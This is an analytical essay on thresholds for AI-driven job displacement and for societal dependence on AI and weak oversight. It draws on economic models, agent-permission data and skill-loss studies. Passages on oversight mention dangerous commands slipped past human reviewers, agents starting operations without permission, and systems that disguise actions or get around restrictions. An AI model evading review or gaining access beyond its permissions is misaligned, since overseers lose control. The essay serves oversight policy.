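Waiting periods and caps on research computing would slow the arrival of more capable AI, but they would not limit how fast firms replace workers with AI they can already buy. Thresholds for economic displacement therefore need to be based on economic measures, such as unemployment, wages or labour's share of income. Several candidates come from economic models, but a level that signals danger in one model can be harmless in another.

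### From an automated task to a lost wage

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A lawyer's job, for example, includes reviewing contracts. AI can augment the lawyer, who then reviews more contracts in a day, or it can automate the review, so that the firm pays for software and computing instead of the lawyer's time.

Even augmentation can reduce the number of lawyers that firms need. Clients order more reviews when reviews get cheaper, but the increase is limited because they also need negotiation and court work, which are no cheaper. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 10% fall in the price of one task raises demand for it by only about 5%. On that assumption, firms need about 9% fewer reviewers if AI makes each one 20% more productive.

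Automation moves the whole payment for a task from workers to the owners of capital, even when the firm saves little. If software does a $100 review for $95, workers lose $100 of income and the economy gains $5. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. It can hurt workers more than a much more productive technology would, because it creates little new wealth to spend on other work.

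Several forces counteract displacement. When automation makes goods cheaper, people spend the money they save on things that still require human labour. New tasks also emerge for workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, but from 1987 to 2017 they emerged only about half as fast as existing tasks were automated. Investment also gives the remaining workers more equipment, which raises what each can produce and earn.

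All of this takes time, and displaced workers have to live through it. In normal times, about 22% of unemployed Americans find a job each month. Of those who do, only one in seven switches between "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) and other occupations. AI could force many more people to make that switch.

### When wages collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive an exact condition for a collapse in wages. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.) Wages collapse when

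$$\frac{K}{L} \le \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, *L* is the amount of labour, and *K* is the stock of capital, such as machines and computers. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour.

Workers earn more than machines as long as the tasks that only people can do are the bottleneck. As automation spreads, the same machines have to cover more tasks and the same workers crowd into fewer. Eventually workers are no scarcer in their remaining tasks than machines are in the automated ones. Some workers then have to do tasks that machines can also do, and everyone's wage drops to what a machine earns.

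| Share of tasks machines can do | Capital per worker at or below which wages collapse |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

Wages are hardest to sustain in the last stretch of automation, because raising the share of automated tasks from 90% to 95% more than doubles the capital per worker needed to keep wages from collapsing. Wage trends are also a poor warning of a collapse. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before the collapse is complete at 91%.

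Current data can't establish this threshold because nobody has measured what share of tasks is automated. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 60.8% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital per worker, figures they chose to match a labour share of 66%. If capital stayed at that level, wages in their model would collapse when machines could do 82% of tasks, and would end up at little more than a third of their starting level.

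Capital grows, so the effect on wages depends on whether investment keeps pace with automation. If some tasks always remain for people, the threshold is a maximum rate of automation. On Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages collapse if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by more than 18% a year. Below 9% a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Their business-as-usual scenario has a rate of 1%. The 18% limit is the rate at which capital would grow in an almost fully automated economy. That rate is very high, and if capital could grow at only 5% a year, the limit would also be 5%.

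If machines can eventually do every task, no amount of saving prevents wages from collapsing. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse after about three years when full automation takes five. They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse in that scenario too, but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. At the business-as-usual pace, wages collapse after 25 years if production depends even modestly on a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals.

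Other models predict less bleak outcomes from full automation. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek, finds that full automation robustly lowers the labour share but that wages may rise or fall, because workers would receive a rapidly shrinking share of a rapidly growing output.

### The model behind the 2030 scenarios

The collapse condition does not include dates. The newer model by Korinek and colleagues covers the years to 2030 and starts from measurements of how people use AI now. It separates cognitive occupations, which employ 62.4% of workers and are directly affected by AI, from all other occupations, which are not directly affected.

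The model first calculates how much AI adds to productivity. It multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect by the share of that work for which people use it. In the middle scenario these are 30% and 40%, so AI is involved in 12% of all work. Multiplying that 12% by the cost saving on each task and by labour's 60% share of income gives a productivity gain of about 3%.

The next equations calculate how workers and owners split the gain. In the middle scenario, automation reduces labour's share of income by about 6.8%. Spending then shifts back towards the work people still do, because automated tasks have become cheap and the rest have not, and this restores about 2%. AI also raises demand for computers and other capital faster than anyone can supply them, so their owners charge more, which reduces labour's share by another 1.5%. The net effect is to lower the labour share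 by roughly 6%, from 60% to about 56% of income.

Unemployment rises above its normal level because wages for cognitive work fall too slowly to keep everyone employed, and the people firms lay off need time to find other work. The number unemployed at any moment is the normal number plus everyone who has lost a cognitive job and not yet found work elsewhere.

AI also speeds up research in the model, but only slightly. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is just 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would have been otherwise. Better research doesn't improve AI in the model, so the model cannot produce the self-accelerating progress that Tadepalli describes. A user who expects such progress has to manually set a higher AI capability for 2030.

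### How the economists chose the pace and the disruption

| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect (14% in mid-2026) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI (10% in mid-2026) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
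| New human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ease of switching to the other group of occupations | As now | About half | About a quarter |
| Share of their hiring gap that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The 14% starting point comes from a measure of which work tasks people already use Anthropic's Claude for, and the 10% starting point comes from a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI. Korinek and colleagues set the second starting point below 18% because firms that adopt AI use it for only a few of their tasks.

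The values for 2030 are assumptions, though some are anchored to data. For example, about half of the conversations on Claude's website look like automation, as do three-quarters of the requests that come through other companies' software. In the modest scenario, new tasks appear at the same rate as in recent history, while in the extreme scenario AI creates none. There is no precedent for how hard it is to switch occupations in the extreme scenario, because AI has not yet displaced many people.

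Most inputs become harsher from left to right, but the last becomes more favorable. Employers in growing occupations advertise jobs five times as fast in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Slower recruitment would presumably raise unemployment above the figures below.

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
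| GDP growth over the year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

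Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Even in the substantial scenario, the labour share falls almost as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario, about 13% of the labour force loses cognitive work, and by 2030 jobs elsewhere have replaced only a little over a third of that loss. Yet the average wage rises, so the economy is far from the collapse that Korinek and Suh describe.

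### The point at which workers as a group fall behind

A rising average wage can hide a loss, because it leaves out people without jobs. Total labour income includes them, at zero. It equals GDP multiplied by the labour share, so AI lowers it only if the labour share falls by more than GDP rises. If GDP is *g* above its path without AI, and the labour share would otherwise have stayed at 60%, the break-even level is

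$$s^{*} = \frac{60\%}{1+g}$$

In the extreme scenario, *g* is 32.4%, so the break-even labour share is 60/1.324, or about 45.3%. The model gives a labour share of 45.2%. Multiplying the rounded figures puts labour income 0.3% below the no-AI path, while Korinek and colleagues add up the two groups' wages directly and put it 0.5% above. Either way, the economy is about a third larger than on the no-AI path, but workers as a group get almost none of the gain, while capital income is 81% higher.

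The break-even labour share falls as AI raises GDP, so a fixed labour share is a poor threshold. At a share of 50%, workers are worse off if AI has raised GDP by 15%, when break-even is 52.2%, but better off if AI has raised it by 25%, when break-even is 48%.

Whether workers gain also depends on the baseline. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 40% higher than in mid-2026, which puts labour income about 5% above its 2026 level. This is a small gain over workers' own past, but no gain over a world without AI. Measured against 2026, workers would break even at a labour share of about 43%. The 2026 baseline is easier to use in practice because nobody can observe the path without AI.

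Some workers can be hurt even if total pay is unchanged. Cognitive workers' combined pay is 31% lower than it would have been, and other workers' pay is higher by nearly the same amount.

### How firmly the model supports the threshold

The extreme scenario comes out almost exactly at break-even partly by accident. The result depends on how readily investors supply more capital when its return rises. Korinek and colleagues say this responsiveness is neither measured nor part of the scenarios. They assume that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3%, though they also tried other values. The 3% figure is a larger increase than five years of saving at historical rates would supply, but they justify it by arguing that investors worldwide finance computing and can build it in a year or two.

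| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP compared with no AI | Break-even labour share | Labour share in the model | Labour income compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | 49.5% | 41.2% | −17% |
| 3% (main case) | +32.4% | 45.3% | 45.2% | About the same |
| 6% | +37.2% | 43.7% | 46.9% | +7% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | 41.9% | 49.1% | +17% |

The last column shows labour income, which is GDP multiplied by the labour share. In this model, the same AI can lower workers' income by a sixth or raise it by a sixth, depending on one uncertain number. Someone could choose that number to get the answer they wanted, so a threshold based on this model should come with the whole range of results.

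A second check varies how quickly cognitive wages fall when demand for cognitive workers drops. The figures are again for the extreme scenario.

| How much of the gap cognitive wages close in a year | Cognitive wage compared with no AI | Unemployment, all workers |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, at once | −42.2% | 3.1% |
| Half (main case) | −11.5% | 11.9% |
| A quarter | −2.9% | 13.9% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | 15.2% |

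A displacement threshold needs to include both unemployment and cognitive wages, or use a measure such as cognitive workers' combined pay, which falls in both the first and last rows. Unemployment stays below 10% in the first row, even though cognitive workers lose more than two-fifths of their pay, and a threshold based only on cognitive wages would not be met in the last row. Total labour income is unsuitable because it rises in the first row, where other workers gain more than cognitive workers lose.

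### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also had the polling firm Morning Consult survey 10,980 American adults in August 2026. It asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how widely people would use AI at work, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers or help them, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

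The economists ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every survey question about 2030. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, a labour share of 57.2% and unemployment of 4.6%. These figures are outputs of the model, not predictions made by the respondents.

The match depends on how the survey asked about AI's abilities. Typical respondents' answers on the eight tasks implied that AI would be capable of 71% of knowledge work by 2030. But when the survey asked employed people about their own hours, the median cognitive worker expected AI to be able to do only 27% of them. If that figure applied to all cognitive work, AI could affect 17% of the economy's tasks, less than in the modest scenario. People may underestimate the threat to their own jobs, or their estimates may be more accurate there because they know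 those jobs better than they know bookkeeping and contract law.

### What the model leaves out

The model includes no robots, and AI affects only cognitive tasks. This is why other workers' wages can rise by a third in the extreme scenario and why displaced office workers can move into other jobs. Cheap and capable robots would remove that option. Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios at 2030 largely for this reason.

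The model also has no recessions or financial crises. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that it calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy it. In reality, people who lose their jobs spend less, which may lead other firms to lay off staff. In the model, displaced workers who switch occupations also immediately earn the full wage of their new group, whereas studies of past layoffs found lasting losses of 10–20%. Both simplifications make the scenarios look milder than they might be.

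Leaving out policy responses could overstate or understate the harm from displacement. Governments might retrain workers, support their incomes or slow the adoption of AI, but they might do any of these badly.

### A threshold in the ratio of capital to labour

*In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand*, by Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues (2024), focuses mainly on how lost jobs lead to lost spending. The researchers suspect that above some ratio of AI capital to labour, job creation can no longer make up for displacement, so falling incomes and falling demand reinforce each other. To see whether this is plausible, they used Australian data to build a system dynamics model, which tracks how a few quantities accumulate and drain over time.

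In the model, a faster rise in the ratio of capital to labour leaves more people unemployed or with too few hours, which also holds down everyone else's wages. Higher productivity makes some goods cheaper but doesn't lower costs such as housing. A "consumption index" combines the two effects to show how much the average person can buy.

Capital per worker grew by 1.8% a year in Australia between 1995 and 2023. Occhipinti and colleagues compared a continuation of that trend with three faster rates. The results are medians for mid-2050.

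| Yearly growth in the ratio | Size of the ratio in 2050 (2023 = 1) | People without enough work | Disposable income per person | What the average person can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.9 | +37% | −13% | −8% |
| 7% | 6.2 | +98% | −26% | −21% |
| 10% | 13.1 | +137% | −32% | −28% |

Occhipinti and colleagues give no single threshold ratio, because the threshold depends on how many jobs the economy creates. When the ratio grows slowly, extra job creation is enough to keep consumption up. When it grows by 7% a year, even creating jobs at six times the usual rate only postpones the decline in consumption. They equate growth of 11% a year with AI replacing a quarter of current work. In that case, Australia would have to create jobs at 10.8 times its usual rate to prevent a fall in consumption over 20 years.

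These numbers are more illustrative than empirical. The study's stated aim was to show that a threshold could plausibly exist, and much of the result follows from the assumption that a faster-rising ratio puts people out of work. In the equations Occhipinti and colleagues describe, lower consumption also does not cause further layoffs. The model can therefore show demand dropping below its usual path, but not the self-reinforcing decline that would make the threshold a point of no return.

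In Korinek and Suh's model, by contrast, more capital per worker protects wages because it keeps human labour scarce. The models conflict because Korinek and Suh separate the number of machines from the number of tasks machines can do, while Occhipinti and colleagues use one number for both. A government that monitored only capital per worker could not tell whether a rise was good or bad for workers. It would also need to know whether the new capital was helping people with their tasks or taking the tasks over.

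### Where the United States stands

The latest American figures are far from the extreme scenario. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4.0%. One economist it quotes called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because so few people who want work lack it. Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so real wages fell.

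Unemployment fell because the labour force shrank, by 178,000 people in November and by a million over the year. If all of the million had stayed and counted as unemployed, the rate would be roughly 4.5%, close to the 4.6% of the substantial scenario for 2030. Nothing suggests that AI drove most of them out. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker attributes the low need for new jobs to near-zero net immigration. But the calculation shows how any unemployment threshold can miss displacement, because people who give up looking for work are no longer counted as unemployed. The model also leaves them out, because it assumes that everyone displaced keeps looking. The share of all adults who have jobs does not depend on who is looking, but it also falls as the population ages. It was 59.3% in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report*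 (2026).

The labour share is harder to compare. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, reports a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, whereas Korinek and colleagues start from 60%, a conventional value for the United States. Applying the 45.3% threshold to Brown's figure would raise the alarm too soon, after a fall of about 15% instead of the 25% that the example requires. The equivalent break-even share for a starting point of 53% is 40%.

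These figures cannot yet show which scenario is under way, because all three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. The first signs may appear in narrower groups of workers. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) notes that employment has grown more slowly among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

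### When displacement becomes catastrophic

Unemployment of 12% would exceed the peak after the 2008 financial crisis, when the annual rate came close to 10%. The economy recovered from that crisis, so a high rate alone isn't a catastrophe if the term means harm that is hard to reverse. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse both in a burst of automation and under full automation, and for several years a worker could not tell the two apart. Wages recover by themselves after the burst, but under full automation they never do, and people depend on whatever they own or receive from others.

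Many economists would say that even a permanent loss of wages need not be a catastrophe if governments share the gains. Anthropic takes this position in its framework, arguing that the main challenge is distribution, not growth. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income to what it would have been without AI. Everyone else would still be more than 20% better off than without AI.

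This view implies a threshold, the point at which compensating the losers would cost more than the whole gain. The extreme scenario falls well short of the threshold, since compensation would take only about a third of the gain. But when Korinek and colleagues combined the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's disruption and a slow supply of capital, GDP rose by only 7.2%, and compensation would have taken 84% of the gain. High growth is therefore partly a safeguard, and mediocre AI that firms adopt widely may be the harder case for policy.

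Even if there is enough money for transfers, it may not be paid out. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that transfers on this scale have no precedent as a response to new technology, and that the American regions hurt by Chinese imports mostly went without compensation. Occhipinti and colleagues add that disputes over redistribution can cause conflict even in times of plenty.

The deeper objection, familiar from arguments about gradual disempowerment, is that a transfer replaces income but not the bargaining power that came with work. A later government could cut the payment, and people who live on it could do little to resist. The economists Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek share part of this concern. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, they list rising concentration of power as a challenge alongside the displacement of labour.

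Those who hold this view prefer measures that take effect before people lose their leverage. Occhipinti and colleagues propose shorter working days at full pay and a fund that companies pay into when they automate jobs. Korinek and Suh consider slowing automation and reserving some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. In their model, both measures can keep labour scarce and wages high, although society loses a growing amount of output when automation is slowed. Another option is to give everyone a stake in capital. This meets part of the objection because owners don't need a new vote each year to receive their dividends, but they still depend on a government that protects their property.

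The optimists have the better case in the extreme scenario for 2030, because about 88% of the labour force still has work and demand for workers outside the cognitive occupations is so high that their leverage has probably grown. The pessimists' case is stronger in the economy that Korinek and Suh describe after a collapse. With ten units of capital per worker, labour receives a tenth as much income as capital, or about 9% of the total, and its share keeps shrinking as capital accumulates.

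No model locates the point between 45% and 9% at which people could no longer win compensation they did not already have. Break-even in labour income is a reasonable early warning because it comes while employers still need most people. In the extreme scenario, however, it would leave little time, because the labour share falls by 15 points in less than four years, mostly after 2027. A legislature that waited until break-even to design a transfer would already need to find 9% of GDP.

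## Setting thresholds for dependence on AI and weak oversight

The labour share shows how much employers still need people. Loss of control depends more on how much people need AI and whether they could manage without it. Suppose two countries buy the same AI system to help run their power grids. In the first, the system recommends changes, engineers carry them out, and once a month the engineers run the grid without it. In the second, the system makes the changes itself, and most of the engineers who could run the grid have retired. If the system starts to behave strangely, the first country can switch it off and lose some efficiency, while the second has to either keep a faulty controller running or accept a blackout.

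A test of the system's abilities would give the same result in both countries, so a threshold that distinguishes them has to measure social conditions. Threat models for loss of control depend on at least five such conditions. The indicators in this table are illustrative.

| Condition | Possible indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's access to critical systems | Share of power, water, payment and hospital systems that AI can change, as opposed to only read | Ten systems that all run the same model may fail together |
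| The permissions AI holds | Share of consequential actions it takes without approval | People may approve requests without reading them |
| Human skill left to take over | Results when staff do the work without AI | A good average can hide a shortage of people for the hardest tasks |
| Speed of institutional response | Time from the first sign of trouble to containment, measured in drills | Drills cover only the failures that somebody thought of |
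| Cost of switching AI off | Losses per day when an organisation runs without it | A one-day trial misses costs that build up over weeks |

### Limiting what AI can reach and do

Stix and colleagues decline to set a capability threshold for loss of control. They would rather limit a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions, all of which people decide.

An AI system's deployment context is both where it is used and what it does there. An army might use one system to transliterate old documents and another to select targets. Both work in a military environment, but only the targeting system is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context. In such a context, a malfunction would do severe harm, and events are too complex or fast for people to stop the failure from spreading. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. They would rule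 out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

An affordance is a resource through which the system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or a cloud account. A permission is an authorisation to use that resource in a particular way. A system that can open a social media site has an affordance, but it may lack permission to post. For each affordance, Stix and colleagues ask whether the task requires it and what else the system could do with it.

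These limits are easier to check than a system's inclinations, because somebody has to write them down to put them into effect. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose scoring an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) from the code that runs it. The score depends on how much impact the code lets the agent have and how much oversight it provides for, so an inspector doesn't need to run the agent.

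Stix and colleagues expect competition to weaken the limits over time. A very capable system might also persuade people to give it more access, or find a way around the restrictions.

### How much an approval is worth

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some data on the permissions people actually grant. It analysed 998,481 actions that agents took using the company's models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. That is reassuring, though 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions, and the company could not see everything its customers had built around the agents.

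People also give AI agents more freedom as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some had apparently stopped approving every step and were watching for trouble instead. Under a threshold based on the share of unapproved actions, this change would count only as a loss of oversight.

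Human approval may provide little oversight. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic reports hiring 1,053 professional testers and slipping a dangerous command into what looked like a routine permission request. Human review caught 13.6% of these commands. "Auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks commands and lets the safe ones run, caught 89%. If human reviewers caught the same share everywhere, having a person involved in 73% of actions would stop only about 10% of the dangerous ones.

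The catch rate would be a better indicator of oversight than the approval rate, which measures only how often somebody approved a request. An organisation could measure the catch rate by planting harmless copies of dangerous requests in its own systems and counting how many its staff stop.

Automated checking improves the catch rate but can deepen dependence. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, so people get less practice at spotting its mistakes. The 89% figure comes from a company that sells the product and was measured on commands that researchers planted, so it is weak evidence about a model that deliberately disguises its actions.

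### The state of vulnerability as a threshold

The "state of vulnerability", in which a malfunction is enough to cause a loss of control, also covers access that an AI system could obtain by itself. A society can therefore enter this state either because people grant a system too much access or because a system exploits a security flaw to get access that nobody meant it to have. An audit of permissions would detect the excessive grants but could easily miss the security flaw.

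METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

The state of vulnerability is hard to use as a threshold because Stix and colleagues cannot say when a society would cross it. Their definition requires the AI to have "sufficient capabilities" to cause a loss of control, so an assessor must still work out which capabilities are sufficient, the question their proposal was meant to avoid. They also don't show how strict the limits need to be.

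One usable rule is to compare how fast a failure spreads with how fast people can stop it. Suppose faulty commands from the grid's AI system would cause a national blackout in 10 minutes. Operators need 4 minutes to notice, 5 to reach somebody with the authority to intervene, and 3 to switch to manual control, for a total of 12 minutes, which is too slow. If the government lets the operators on duty act without asking, the response takes 7 minutes and they prevent the blackout. The country has then moved to the safe side of the threshold with the same AI. It would be back on the dangerous side if a new version of the system could cause the blackout in 5 minutes.

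If a society enters the state of vulnerability, Stix and colleagues want it to keep any loss of control "suspended" through monitoring, technical restraints and emergency plans that officials can carry out quickly. Any change in the system's abilities, permissions or use would require a new assessment, because people may not know which safeguard had been preventing a loss of control.

### What it costs to switch off

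A country can depend on an AI system so heavily that it can't turn the system off without unacceptable harm, even if the off switch works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives this dependence as one reason to doubt that an off switch is enough, and argues that people need to ask whether they can reverse a decision to delegate in practice, as well as on paper.

The effect of dependence on this decision is easy to calculate. If *L* is the harm a malfunction would do, *C* the cost of switching the system off, and *p* the probability that it really is malfunctioning, then a shutdown is worth its cost when

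$$p \times L > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose a malfunctioning AI system would cause $10 billion of harm, and shutting it down would prevent all of it. If one country can switch to manual control for $10 million, its government should do so once it thinks there is a 0.1% chance of a malfunction. If a shutdown would cost another country $2 billion, its government should wait until it thinks the chance is 20%. If a shutdown would cost more than $10 billion, a government would leave the system on even if it were certain of the malfunction.

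The early signs of a malfunction are often ambiguous, so a country that needs strong evidence will tend to act late. A government could set a threshold by deciding how weak a suspicion it wants to be able to act on. To be free to act on a 1% suspicion, it must keep the cost of a shutdown below $100 million. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend backup systems, staff who keep their expertise, and rehearsals of the switch to manual control, all of which reduce *C*.

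### A model of skill and delegation

Backup systems are of little use if nobody remembers how to run them. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how people might lose that ability. Their model has two equations:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\,\big[\gamma (K-H) + \delta D\big]$$

*H* is human capability at a given kind of work, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence). *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, and *K* is the AI's capability on the same scale as *H*.

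The first equation describes how skill changes. People learn at a rate α by doing the tasks they don't delegate. They learn faster when they already have some skill, and more slowly as they approach mastery. The small number ε, set to 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning slowly. People forget at a rate β, in proportion to how much they delegate.

In the second equation, delegation grows when AI is better at the work than people are and when other people are delegating too. The parameters γ and δ set the strength of these two effects, respectively. Together, the equations form a loop in which delegation erodes skill, the loss of skill widens the AI's lead, and the wider lead encourages more delegation.

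Park and colleagues simulated 100 people who learn, forget and delegate in this way, with some randomness and occasional AI failures. When *K* was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 80%. It ended at 59% when *K* was 0.85, 16% at 0.90 and less than 5% at 0.95. The drop was steepest at about 0.85, which they call the critical threshold, *K\**. The paradox that a better tool leaves its users less capable takes its name from an ecological model in which a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

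The threshold of 0.85 depends heavily on the simulated people's starting point, which is about 80% skill with about 10% of tasks delegated. In the equations, a society with full skill and no delegation is stable at any *K* below 1. With Park and colleagues' baseline values (γ = δ = 0.5), the second equation means that delegation grows whenever *K* is greater than *H* − *D*.

| | Society A | Society B |
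|---|---|---|
| Skill (*H*) | 95% | 80% |
| Share of tasks delegated (*D*) | 2% | 10% |
| Delegation grows if *K* is above | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| What follows if *K* is 0.85 | Delegation shrinks and skill rises | Delegation grows until skill collapses |

The same AI is harmless in A and ruinous in B, so if the equations are roughly right, a government should monitor the gap between skill and delegation at least as closely as AI's capability. The exact levels in the table are less reliable. The simulation's threshold is higher than B's 0.70, presumably because the simulation includes AI failures and a limit on the range of tasks AI can do, which Park and colleagues call "scope". Neither equation includes scope.

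### Where the numbers come from

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate from four published findings. If skill falls by a fraction *d* over a time *t*, their estimate is

$$\beta = \frac{-\ln(1-d)}{t}$$

| Activity | Decline they used | Period | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams, after practising with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Finding growths in the bowel, after using AI | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
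| Spatial memory, with GPS navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Airline pilots' awareness of their situation | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

Each rate comes from a single observation, so the curve was bound to fit, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. In the same units, the doctors' estimated rate of forgetting is about 43 times the pilots'. Under constant conditions, the doctors would lose half their skill in eight months and the pilots in 29 years. A threshold that suits one profession could therefore be badly wrong for another.

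The finding about doctors is probably the strongest of the four. Budzyn and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists and found that their detection rate without AI fell by about a fifth after three months of using it. The other findings are weaker evidence of forgetting. Bastani and colleagues found that students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17% below classmates who had practised without it, but they may have learned less in the first place. The GPS figure comes from a correlation between GPS use and decline in spatial memory, which does not show how large the decline was. Park and colleagues treated the share of pilots who failed a test, 38%, as the average loss of skill, but the true loss would be much smaller if those pilots had only just failed.

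Park and colleagues' main test uses mathematics scores from the PISA school tests in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The first equation accounts for about 95% of the variation with only three adjustable numbers. Two simpler kinds of curve fit slightly better, but they need 16 and 30. However, the test uses internet adoption in place of delegation to AI, and the scores might have fallen for other reasons. Park and colleagues also supplied the adoption figures from outside the model, without using the second equation, so the feedback loop that produces the threshold remains untested. They call *K\** a hypothesis and say that confirming it would take studies that follow people for years.

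They measure *K* by dividing an AI model's score by an expert's score on each of four tests, covering knowledge, coding, medicine and law, and averaging the results. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, just past the critical threshold, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. On this measure, the world has been above the threshold for more than three years, which suggests that exam scores are a poor measure of what AI can take over at work. It neither confirms nor refutes the model, because a step in the simulation has no fixed length and nobody can say when the collapse should be visible.

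Park and colleagues also simulated a remedy in which people must do some of their work without AI. At a *K* of 0.9, reserving a fifth of tasks for unaided practice raises final skill from 16% to 31%. They describe this as preserving 92% more capability, which is correct, but people still lose more than half of the skill they started with. Keeping 53% requires unaided practice on two-fifths of tasks. An organisation that set aside one day a week for unaided practice because of the 92% figure could still end up without enough people able to take over.

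### Whether lost skill comes back

Airline pilots are a well-known case of skill loss under automation. In a study by Casner and Schooler, cited by Park and colleagues, pilots who had relied on autopilot for years failed simulator tasks they had previously mastered. Park and colleagues say the pilots kept most of their physical flying skills but lost more of the mental ones, such as keeping track of the aircraft's situation, which automation had taken over completely. The evidence on physical skills is mixed, since another study they cite, by Haslbeck and Hoermann, reports that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills.

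The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low. Pilots are in a good position to relearn, because aviation still has simulators, instructors and regular tests. Practice is therefore a plausible remedy for their loss of skill, but neither study measured how much skill pilots regained with it, so the studies don't show that it works.

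Park and colleagues are far more pessimistic about whole societies. They write that a society which delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it, but their equation does not support this. With their baseline values, people who delegate everything fall from 80% skill to 5% in 92 steps. If they then stop delegating entirely, they return to 80% in 82 steps. Even from zero, they reach 50% in about 92 steps, whereas the paper's supplement gives 2,000. In calculating the larger figure, Park and colleagues seem to have overlooked that learning speeds up as skill returns.

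In the model, people stay dependent on AI because of the second equation. As long as AI is available and better than they are, they keep delegating and never practice doing the work themselves. Stopping is unattractive, which is the same obstacle as when switching AI off would cause large losses.

Relearning could be harder in reality than in the equation, which is based on the assumption that somebody can still teach the skill. Park and colleagues recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships for this reason. Average skill is therefore an incomplete indicator. If 5% of a country's engineers can run the grid by hand, they can train the rest, but if every engineer remembers only 5% of the job, there may be nobody to teach it. A threshold for skill should include a minimum number of people who can do the whole job and teach it.

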